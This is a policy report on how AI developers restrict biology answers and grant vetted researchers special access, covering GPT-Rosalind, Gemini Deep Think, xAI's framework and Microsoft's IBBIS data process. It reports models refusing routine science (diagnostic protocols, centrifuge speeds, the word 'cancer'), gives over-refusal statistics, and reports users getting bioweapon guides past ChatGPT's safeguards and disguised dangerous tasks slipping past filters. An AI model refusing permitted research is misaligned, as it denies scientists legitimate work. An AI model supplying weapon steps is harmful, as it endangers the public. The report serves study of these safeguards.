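OpenAI's later work on protein design also suggests that general models no longer need a specialist version to do advanced biology. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. An internal research model matched or beat specialized biology models on many of the tasks. In laboratory tests with the company Onava, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed signs of binding to five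 targets, although specialized models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates to test. If OpenAI's mainline models can do this much biology, its public and restricted products will differ mainly in which answers OpenAI releases, and to whom.

OpenAI also changed its risk tests. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes one test on how coronaviruses enter cells through ACE2, the human cell protein that the COVID-19 virus attaches to, and another on the shell of AAV, a small virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Both subjects are important in medicine, but the coronavirus test in particular covers knowledge an attacker might want. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that safety training can't hide a model's knowledge. Scored this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the threshold for High capability on three of four evaluations. OpenAI classified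 the model as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, the same cyber level as Astra.

### Named users and reported results

OpenAI named many more partners for GPT-Rosalind than it had for anything in 2025. At the launch it said it was working with the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the nonprofit Allen Institute for research, and Thermo Fisher Scientific, which had already agreed to use OpenAI's models in its business. McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain would advise customers on how to use the model. Novo Nordisk, a large drug company that was also a customer for Anthropic's Claude, joined in June.

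These organizations had access to the model or planned to use it, but OpenAI did not report what they had achieved. Mishal Patel, an executive at Novo Nordisk, welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how GPT-Rosalind could help drug discovery. Among the biodefense partners, Fourth Eon was looking forward to testing the model, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how AI tools could help its scientists find better candidates for drugs and vaccines, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add GPT-Rosalind to a system that screens altered enzymes, partly to study emerging biological threats. OpenAI was also giving access to CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics and whose work at the time included the Ebola outbreak.

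OpenAI estimates that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from target selection to US approval, so it would be unfair to expect finished drugs within months. A company could still report smaller, earlier results, such as how many of the model's suggested experiments worked.

The closest thing to an outside result came from a test that OpenAI ran with Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies. They tested the April model on unpublished RNA sequences, so it could not have seen the answers in training. The model had to predict what a sequence would do and then propose new sequences. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier human expert scores in prediction, and around the 84th percentile in design.

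Scoring the model on the best of ten attempts overstates its performance relative to the humans unless they had as many tries, and OpenAI did not report how many they had. In a real project, a scientist would also need to know which of the ten submissions was best before spending money to test it.

OpenAI's other launch results were more modest. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks that includes searching the literature and designing protocols, GPT-Rosalind beat the mainline GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. It improved most on designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment.

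### Two ways to apply

A biologist whose questions ChatGPT won't answer in detail can now ask her organization to apply for access to either a mainline model or GPT-Rosalind. Applications for a mainline model go through a form on OpenAI's website, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains how to apply for GPT-Rosalind.

| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind |
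| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Mainline models | The models OpenAI calls its most capable in biology |
| Contract | An existing agreement, or OpenAI's standard services agreement | An Enterprise or Business agreement, or the academic plan |
| Levels of access | One | Discovery and Research |
| Change in biology restrictions | Not specified on the form | Fewer refusals, by an amount that depends on the model and level |
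| Special routes | None listed | US university laboratories, governments and biodefense developers |

The first route is open to organizations that have never dealt with OpenAI. An applicant without an OpenAI account number can enter "N/A," and the standard services agreement then applies. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organization. The research must fit the institution's mission, so a university virology department would have an easier time than a software company new to virus research.

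The broad list of approved uses includes vaccine development, data analysis, biosafety, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence," which presumably covers an investor checking a biotech company's claims. An approved organization can use the access only for the activities in its application, and it must tell OpenAI if important details change.

OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insider risk, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees the use of the program. The organization must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorized access. In a small laboratory, the professor would probably have to take on the oversight role and monitor her own students. OpenAI tells applicants to tick the statements that apply, so it is unclear whether it would reject a laboratory that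 leaves one blank.

The terms heavily favour OpenAI. Customers must cover third-party claims, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. It can also change the terms by posting new ones on the page. A laboratory that planned a three-year project around this access would risk losing it on any day.

The form's biggest omission is what applicants gain from approval. OpenAI wrote that approved organizations can use its mainline models for legitimate biology, but anyone can already do that to some extent. It did not list the models, subjects or kinds of detail that approval unlocks, so applicants have to accept the duties without knowing how much more information they will get from the model.

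OpenAI reviews each application for GPT-Rosalind and decides which of two levels, Discovery or Research, the organization qualifies for. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, writing code and planning experiments, and it uses GPT-5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and gives access to a less closely monitored version of GPT-5.5 and to GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI sells as GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization approved for Discovery needs a further review to move to Research.

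Offering more than one level of access is a sensible change from 2025, when OpenAI described only one kind of less restricted model. A team that analyses cancer genomes doesn't need detailed help with growing viruses, and OpenAI can approve the team more readily if its access excludes that help. But the help page doesn't list the questions each level permits, so a virologist can't tell in advance whether the Discovery level would be enough.

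An approved organization then has to control its own users. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and prices and activates access. In Enterprise workspaces, administrators should leave the model off for ordinary members and turn it on for a group of approved scientists. GPT-Rosalind-6 starts with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it is off by default. According to Infobae, customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision.

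OpenAI forbids customers to pass their access on. A company approved for the API can build GPT-Rosalind into its internal tools, but it can't offer the model to outsiders in a product. The rule closes the gap that the virologists' disguised requests to Claude had exposed. A start-up that uses OpenAI's models only through another company's platform must therefore apply for its own access.

Approved customers do not automatically get "Zero Data Retention," under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. OpenAI asks institutional applicants to review the available data-handling options, so some institutions may be able to get it, which would somewhat limit OpenAI's monitoring.

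### What became of the 2025 program

The form for mainline models closely resembles the Life Science Research Special Access Program. Both are for vetted organizations that want to use OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology, and the form supplies many of the terms missing in 2025. OpenAI most likely replaced the old program with the new one under a different name. But OpenAI does not mention the 2025 program on the form, the GPT-Rosalind help page or the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and in July 2026 its original help article still described that program as being built.

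OpenAI has not published how many organizations have applied by either route, how many it has approved or rejected, or whether it has ever revoked access. The named partners show that GPT-Rosalind is in use, but there is no comparable list for the mainline form. A laboratory that asked its account representative for an application in 2025 can't tell from OpenAI's pages whether that request still counts or it has to start again.

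## What Google, xAI, Microsoft and other developers offered

Google, xAI and Microsoft also limited access to biology-related tools or information in 2025. Google let research organizations test an unreleased system for generating scientific hypotheses, and later added biology safeguards to its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model. Microsoft arranged for scientists to request sensitive data from one of its studies through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Only xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, described something resembling special access, saying it might make exceptions to its biology filters.

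| | Restriction | Route to more access | Names given | In operation in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's AI co-scientist | The whole system, which was not public | Apply to become a tester | Research collaborators, but no testers | A program taking applications |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Help that would materially assist an attack | None mentioned in the model card | None | Safeguards for users in general |
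| xAI's Grok | Detailed help with critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | Exceptions at xAI's discretion | None | Filters, with no exception on record in the framework |
| Microsoft's protein study | Sensitive data and code | Apply through IBBIS | The study's authors, but no approved applicants | A request process |

### Google's tester program for the AI co-scientist

Google announced the AI co-scientist on 19 February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes a group of AI agents built on Gemini 2.0, one of Google's mainline models. A scientist types in a research goal, such as understanding how a disease-causing microbe spreads (Google, *We're launching a new AI system for scientists*, 2025). One agent proposes hypotheses, others criticize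 and rank them, and another improves the best ones. The scientist receives hypotheses, an overview of the research and suggested experimental protocols.

Google invited research organizations worldwide to apply for access through its Trusted Tester Program. They applied with a Google Form, according to R&D World, and could use the system through its own interface or connect their software to it through an API. Google's announcement set no conditions about laboratory safety, computer security or existing contracts, though the form may have asked about them.

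Google named no testers in the announcement, but it named the institutions of its outside co-authors: Imperial College London and its partner the Fleming Initiative, Stanford University, Houston Methodist Hospital and Sequome. These co-authors had worked with the system before the program opened. Their results show what the system could do, but not whom Google later accepted as testers.

In one project, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. In laboratory tests, the drugs inhibited several lines of leukaemia cells at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use. In another project, it proposed new treatment targets for liver scarring, and treatments aimed at those targets showed promise in liver tissue grown from human cells. Google left the details of that work to a later report from Stanford. Both results came from cells in a dish,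 so they are far from showing that patients would benefit.

The Imperial researchers tested the co-scientist differently, on a question they had already answered but not published. They asked it how certain pieces of DNA come to be present in many species of bacteria, a question related to antibiotic resistance, and it proposed the same mechanism they had found. The researchers released two manuscripts on the discovery to coincide with Google's announcement. The result is good evidence that the system can find a correct explanation when an expert asks the right question, but weaker evidence of how useful it would be to a team that doesn't yet know which question to ask.

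Google seems to have limited access mainly because the product was at an early stage. It wanted outside organizations to evaluate the system's strengths and limitations, and the limitations it listed concerned quality, such as weak literature reviews and a need for better fact-checking. Google did say it wanted to do this "responsibly," and developers have some reason to be cautious with a system that drafts experimental protocols. But Google didn't mention biological weapons in the announcement. Testers got a new tool, with no promise that it would answer questions Google's public models refused.

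### Deep Think and the missing exemption

Google's biology restrictions became more visible in August, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several possible solutions to a problem at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the model had reached the "alert threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, meaning that it might be approaching a dangerous level of capability in those subjects. Google sets this threshold below the dangerous level to give itself time to prepare.

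A model reaches the higher level, CBRN Uplift Level 1, when it can significantly help someone with few resources use dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google said it needed further study to determine whether Deep Think had reached this level. In the meantime it added safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done in May and OpenAI in July.

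The finding depended mainly on expert judgement. Eight specialists from inside Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it was substantially more helpful than web searches for some parts of an attack. But their estimates of how likely an attack was to succeed without the model varied, and Google did not report a trial in which novices tried to do the work.

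Outside testers also found that Deep Think's answers were sometimes specific enough to act on but occasionally contained errors that only an expert would notice. Because those errors would mislead a novice more than a trained virologist, they make the model safer in public hands and strengthen the case for giving professionals fuller answers.

According to the model card, Google used safeguards in the model and the surrounding system to keep the model from materially assisting an attack. It also limited how much each person could use the model. An automated system reviewed usage afterward and passed suspicious conversations to human reviewers, who included specialists in the relevant weapons. Google could then disable an account.

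Google told biologists very little about where the limits were. OpenAI had published categories of restricted biology and some accuracy figures for its monitor, but Google published neither. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Google DeepMind did not even say that it used classifiers to block harmful answers.

Google acknowledged that Deep Think refused some harmless requests. Deep Think did 9.9% worse than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of whether a model follows instructions while staying safe, and Google counts needless refusals as failures to follow instructions. The test isn't specific to biology, so vaccine researchers couldn't use it to estimate how often the new safeguards would block them.

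Deep Think's model card mentions no exemption for vetted researchers and no way to apply for one. Model cards mostly describe tests and safeguards, so Google could still have made private arrangements, but a scientist whom Deep Think had blocked could not have learned of them from the card.

Google gave the full Deep Think model, which had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to selected mathematicians and researchers, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan got a faster version that reached bronze level. The versions differed in how long the model could work on a problem, and nothing in The Decoder's account suggests that the selected researchers faced fewer biology restrictions.

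According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the company later offered scientists, engineers and companies early access to an updated Deep Think through its API. Google presented this as a way to use the model in practical research and engineering, for example to turn a sketch into a 3D-printable object. This kind of early access differs from special access because a laboratory can get a new model months before the public and still have its virology questions blocked.

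By late 2026 Google had moved closer to offering special access for biosecurity, though in cautious terms. The UK government was setting up the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to a government text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, Google DeepMind's scientists will work with the lab on research and "will look to provide trusted access" to Gemini and specialized science models.

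The same text contains more definite commitments from Google's competitors. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, with trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, trusted access and technical support. The government is contributing another £100 million. The text gives no value for Google's contribution and doesn't specify whether "trusted access" would remove any biology safeguards. If it does, one new British laboratory would benefit first, and university virologists elsewhere would still need another way to get access.

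### What xAI's framework allowed

In February 2025, xAI had only a rough plan for biology safeguards. Its *RMF Draft* (2025) lists filters on questions and answers among the measures the company "may potentially utilize." The draft proposes using the Virology Capabilities Test to set a limit, but gives the limit as "X%," with 15% as an example, and leaves the actual number to a future version.

The 20 August version of the Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) was much more specific. It listed five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon where xAI's models should not give detailed information or substantial help: planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding how certain pathogen traits arise, and carrying out laboratory methods. xAI chose these steps with SecureBio and three other outside organizations. It used AI-powered filters to monitor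 conversations for these topics, and users got a brief refusal when a filter detected one.

xAI's list of restricted methods includes growing animal viruses in cells, modifying their genes and measuring how infectious they are. Vaccine researchers do all of these things. The list is more concrete than OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual-use biology, and far more concrete than anything Anthropic published about its classifiers in 2025. A virologist could read it and predict fairly well which of her questions Grok would refuse.

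xAI's framework gives limited information about how well its filters work. xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test before release. If each question had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who needed 40 useful answers would have to ask about 800 questions, which should attract attention. But leaks are unlikely to be random, and someone who finds a wording that works can use it again. The test also included harmless questions, but the framework sets no limit on how many of those the filters may block.

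The framework allows exceptions in two passages. In the first, xAI wrote that it may let its models answer requests that normally trigger heightened safeguards if the requests come from "vetted, highly trusted users" whom it knows to have benign or beneficial purposes. Its examples of such users were outside safety auditors and large enterprise customers under contract, and its one example of a purpose was investigating a model's capabilities to assess risk. A pharmaceutical company might therefore qualify, but the examples don't include a university or a public-health laboratory.

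Read literally, xAI's exception is broader than OpenAI's, which left weaponization requests blocked. It covers requests that carry a foreseeable risk of contributing to weapons of mass destruction, with no category excluded. That breadth makes sense for an auditor, who has to find out what a model would reveal without its safeguards, but it is much harder to justify for an ordinary enterprise customer. xAI may not have intended the exception to go that far.

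In the second passage, which concerns releases in general, xAI wrote that the "full functionality" of its models may be available only to a limited set of trusted parties, partners and government agencies. This could include biology answers, but the examples concern other subjects. One is giving businesses different features from mobile app users, and another is giving a model with dangerous hacking abilities to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers.

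Both passages use the word "may," which left open whether xAI would grant any exceptions. xAI did not name anyone with an exception, describe how it would vet users, provide an application form, or say whether it would watch exempted users more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI also left large gaps in describing their vetting, but each listed some conditions that an applicant could try to meet. A drug company interested in xAI's exception would have had to ask its sales contact whether one existed.

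At the end of the year, xAI replaced this document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, which keeps the earlier warning that AI without safeguards could make biological weapons easier to develop. In the 30 June version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI commits to a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year and expects to change the framework significantly as its models improve. Regular assessments could improve the filters, but they don't give scientists a way to apply for access. It is unclear whether xAI ever turned its permission to make exceptions into a working program.

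### Microsoft's restricted data and code

Microsoft's arrangement controls access to the data and code behind a scientific paper. It is easy to confuse with special access because it also involves vetted scientists and dangerous biology, but those approved do not receive a less restricted chatbot.

The paper, published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, concerned the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software missed. The work involved two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and makers of screening software, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. The team helped them improve their screening and kept the findings confidential until companies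 had widely adopted the improvements.

Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist who worked on the study, recalled in a Microsoft podcast that the major screening platforms had a software fix within a week or two. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what it could safely publish. Some experts wanted everything published so that people could check the work and build better defences, while others thought the details would help an attacker. The reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the sensitive material that the team had left out.

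The team published the paper but placed the most sensitive material with IBBIS. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. A scientist tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and checks that she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. If the committee approves, she receives the data after signing an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

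IBBIS sorts the restricted material by how much it could help someone cause harm. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, who co-wrote the paper, described three levels in the podcast. The first contains the altered protein sequences, the second adds the results of screening them, and the third contains the code. The team asked whether publishing each item would make an attacker's work easier, given what was already public. This let them put back a lot of information they had left out of a draft released in December 2024.

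Alexanian said most people with a good reason should be able to get access. Applicants need a connection to a recognizable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives anyone it rejects a list of reasons, and they can respond if the reasons seem wrong. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described a similar process in 2025. Such a process would be particularly useful to a small laboratory rejected over something it could correct.

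This process is also open to developers of DNA-screening software, whom OpenAI's program left out. They can request real test data through IBBIS without being Microsoft customers.

Because a nonprofit is in charge, Microsoft doesn't have to judge its own customers, though Alexanian's authorship means IBBIS was not a complete outsider to the study. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the program running permanently. Under the plan, IBBIS may release material publicly once the risk has fallen, and a successor could take over if IBBIS closes.

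Sharing data is riskier than giving access to a chatbot in one respect. If OpenAI suspects that a customer is misusing a model, it can read the available records and cut off access. IBBIS can't take back a file that someone has copied, and a confidentiality agreement won't stop a person who is willing to break it. But the committee knows exactly what each file contains before it approves a request, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a less restricted chatbot might tell a scientist over a year of questions.

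When the paper came out, Alexanian still described the process as something she was excited to pilot. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name the committee members or anyone who had received data. The arrangement was still in use the following summer, when Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) withheld the supplementary data from a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and directed researchers to IBBIS to request it.

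Alexanian also said that IBBIS was discussing a similar process with other people who held sensitive data on AI and biology. The process would suit other studies that have a fixed set of files to protect. A developer could also use an outside committee and written reasons in a chatbot program, but it would still have to monitor what each customer did with the model.

### Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Biohub

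Meta and Amazon had published policies on the severe risks of advanced AI by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists them among twelve companies with such policies, along with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The list doesn't include Mistral, a French developer. It also doesn't show whether Meta, Amazon or Mistral offered scientists special access, since a company can have a safety policy without offering such access.

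Meta and Mistral would also have had less use for a special-access program in many cases. By 2025 both had published the weights of a number of their models, so anyone could download those models and run them on their own computers. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but it can't put a classifier between the model and a user who runs it privately. The developer therefore has no block on its own servers from which to exempt a vetted laboratory.

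Biohub, a nonprofit research organization founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, comes closer to offering special access. It offers scientists its own biology models and tools on an online platform that blocks some keywords and sequences by default. Researchers who need them can fill in a short form, the *Request for Research Access*, and approval may take up to 30 days.

The form is from 2026, so it doesn't show that Biohub had the same process in 2025. It also covers tools made for biologists, and a scientist whom Biohub approves would still face the usual restrictions when using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

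## How outside observers received the programs

Most outside comment in 2025 was about the new safeguards. Few people wrote about the plans to let vetted researchers past them, partly because the developers had given them little to assess. Axios's coverage of OpenAI's June announcement discussed the coming risk, the accuracy of the safeguards and the July summit, but did not mention the plan for vetted institutions. Comment on access increased in April 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model that only some scientists could get.

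### Biosecurity organizations

The most favourable assessment in 2025 came from Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she commended OpenAI for treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and letting outsiders attack the safeguards. She thought other developers should copy these practices. She also mentioned that OpenAI had held the biodefense summit it had planned for July.

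Teran was more reserved about trusted access. She asked how the program would balance research needs against security, and what vetting would admit qualified researchers without weakening the safeguards. OpenAI's help-center article only began to answer these questions. She based her praise largely on OpenAI's own account of its safeguards, and wrote that the real test would be how they performed over the following months.

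SecureBio has given the clearest outside support for the idea behind special access. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates, that test whether models refuse the right biology questions. SecureBio thinks models should refuse 249 of them for everyone and answer 144 for everyone. It recommends that models answer the other 149, which concern dual-use research, only for verified researchers. OpenAI promised nearly the same division in 2025.

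SecureBio is not fully independent of the developers, since it has tested OpenAI's models and advised xAI on its filters. It endorsed only the principle of special access. BioTIER measures only what a model refuses, so a developer could get a perfect score while vetting its customers badly.

RAND, a policy research organization, sees restricted access as one of several safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports RAND's warning that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. RAND also recommends screening of the materials an attacker would need, detection of misuse, deterrence, and response. On this view, imperfect vetting is easier to accept, because a supplier might still stop an order from someone a developer had wrongly approved. But the safety of special access also depends partly on suppliers and governments that the developer does not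 control.

By September 2026, journalists were describing trusted access as normal practice. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had programs to vet users for advanced capabilities. This overstated Google's progress in biology, where its plans for trusted access were still tentative later that year. The same article quoted Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who expected a serious incident involving AI and biology within a year, possibly an attack with a biological weapon.

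### What outsiders could check

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that examines AI companies' safety claims, read OpenAI's July system card more sceptically than Teran had. Its *ChatGPT Agent* accepted that the safeguards against misuse were moderately robust but said that sophisticated users might get past them. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that testers found, so it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. The newsletter still rated the work as similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, and better than every other AI company's.

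It also suggested that OpenAI had acted late. The o3 model, released in April 2025, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had never explained why a model with that ability would not meaningfully help a novice.

AI Lab Watch was harshest about security (protecting the model from theft). It called the card's one paragraph on security vacuous and could not tell whether OpenAI was even claiming to meet its own High standard. It also said the standard was so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside." Outsiders also cannot test OpenAI's and Anthropic's assurances about vetted customers with special access, because neither company published results that could prove them wrong.

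AI Lab Watch also doubted that bans would work, because a banned user could open more accounts. This is a point in favour of vetting, since a vaccine company that loses its approval can't easily return under a new identity.

A later Wall Street Journal investigation suggested that OpenAI's safeguards were too permissive. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of the findings, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. According to its public system cards from those months, OpenAI still applied the High biology safeguards to new models, so it is unclear what the lower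 rating changed.

OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse requests too often, because refusals would block health researchers. Special access could have let OpenAI be stricter with the public while hindering science less, because vetted researchers would have had another way to get detailed answers. But in 2025 no OpenAI program had publicly admitted anyone, so stricter rules for the public also applied to scientists.

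### Scientists' reports of blocked work

The complaints from 2025 are mostly anonymous forum posts, which show that safeguards annoyed some scientists but not how many. In *`Terms of use` and `Usage policies` for scientific protocols*, a laboratory user wrote on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT had blocked help with a protocol because it contained "actionable steps." The protocol involved a polymerase, a DNA-copying enzyme that molecular biologists use every day. The user had gone back to an older model and was trying competitors. In *GPT-5 Coding Feels Downgraded*, another user reported that GPT-5 had refused, for safety reasons, to say how fast to spin a centrifuge to separate human cells, while the older GPT-4o worked well.

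One of the named critics in 2026 was Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory. He complained that Claude Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Anthropic later narrowed the model's biology classifier.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, was just as scathing in a post quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." His complaint seems to concern a separate restriction on AI development, which Anthropic had planned to apply without telling users. Anthropic had always planned to notify biologists when their questions went to an older model. After the criticism, it agreed to notify users affected by the AI development restriction too.

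James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, was more forgiving of chatbots that refuse everyone's questions about topics such as which mutations make COVID spread more easily. "It's frustrating," he told TIME in an April 2026 article, reprinted by Jaano Junction as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. "But I think it's the right thing to do."

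Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe the best-documented case of a blocked request in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). The two researchers asked several models about a method for finding infections in patient samples. In this method, laboratories use saponin, a soap-like substance, to break open the human cells in a sample, and an enzyme then destroys the human DNA so that the microbes' DNA is easier to find. Constantinides and Quick wanted to know how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions.

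Quick, an expert molecular biologist, wrote a question about preparing samples for diagnosis and graded the models' answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered and scored 75%. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 60% and 85% at various settings. One of the two best answers, from DeepSeek, took less than four minutes and cost five cents. The scores are a poor guide to which model is best, because they come from one question graded by the person who wrote it. The refusal is still hard to defend, because the question was about diagnosis.

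Constantinides also found Claude inconsistent. In the same week, Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. If the rule were known, scientists could perhaps use another model for certain tasks, but they can't plan around unpredictable blocks.

*Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a model could tell that a user's intentions were good. A model probably can't do this reliably, because an attacker can claim the same intentions.

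### How common are needless refusals?

Two sets of tests published in 2026 give very different impressions. LatchBio, a biotech software company, had AI agents attempt 61 routine research tasks that experts had adapted from published papers. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports refusal rates from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Claude Opus models refused most often. With GPT-5.5, a filter in OpenAI's API blocked 40% of the tasks, while the model itself refused only 4% after thinking about them.

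SecureBio tested 52 models and found that almost all answered nearly all of its 144 harmless prompts. The lowest score was 75%. The models that refused too much did so mostly on questions close to dangerous subjects, and SecureBio concluded that needless refusal was a problem for only a minority of models.

SecureBio left dual-use research out of its harmless set, whereas LatchBio's routine tasks included work with pathogens that require special containment. SecureBio might want a public model to refuse some of that work. Both results could therefore be right, because a student with a textbook question rarely has trouble, while a professional who studies pathogens, the intended user of special access, often does.

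LatchBio also wrote 46 dangerous tasks disguised as ordinary research. Nearly every combination refused these less often than the routine tasks. LatchBio's explanation is that the filters react more to words such as "pathogen" than to the biology itself. The experts had written the dangerous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the filters, but a competent attacker would do the same.

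LatchBio and its partners have an interest in fewer refusals. One partner, Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, described his daily experience using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration."

A high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a safeguard is bad, since some requests should be refused. To help distinguish warranted refusals from unwarranted ones, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) groups 141 prompts into 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set have the same framing but differ in whether the biology is benign, borderline or dual-use. A model that refuses all three is probably reacting to the subject rather than the risk.

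SecureBio's results suggest that developers can tighten safeguards without blocking more harmless work. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of prompts it should decline rose by almost 30%, while it answered the harmless ones as readily as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive in the same period.

### People who tried to get access

No organization seems to have publicly described using Anthropic's exemptions or OpenAI's program in 2025. The few accounts of seeking access come from people who couldn't get it. Several posted anonymously in 2026 in the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. People who got access without trouble would have had little reason to join in.

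The first, a biomedical researcher apparently based in Brazil, had left Codex working overnight before a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a message saying that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access. The researcher had reported blocked protocols about a year earlier and may well have written the polymerase complaint, so the two threads may not be independent evidence.

A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus multiplies in them, and OpenAI blocked the answer. The virologist's university had no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers paid for their own subscriptions. OpenAI's automated help gave circular advice about setting up a workspace and applying. The virologist evidently didn't learn that a university without an account can apply through OpenAI's form for mainline models.

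Another researcher's request to proofread a finished manuscript was blocked. The researcher tried to register, but this did not help because they were working as an individual.

An immunology PhD student in the United States used a personal account that the department paid for. The student, who had already given OpenAI proof of identity, proposed a yearly check for individuals that would include a background check, transcripts or grant numbers, a search for publications, and a questionnaire. This would establish who the student is and whether they work in immunology, but not whether the laboratory handles pathogens safely or supervises its staff. It might be enough for limited access, such as OpenAI's Discovery level for everyday research, but OpenAI offers that level only to organizations.

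### Unequal access

Policy researchers objected that the programs favour scientists at well-connected institutions. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions, which could disadvantage international scientists. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raised the same concern a day later.

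OpenAI has partly met this objection by giving organizations that have never been its customers ways to get access, but its free academic plan is still limited to laboratories at US universities.

Limiting access to organizations is easier to defend than favouring American ones, because a university laboratory in Taiwan can supervise its users and accept legal responsibility as well as one in Ohio. Checking foreign institutions takes more work, however, and OpenAI may have started with American ones for that reason.

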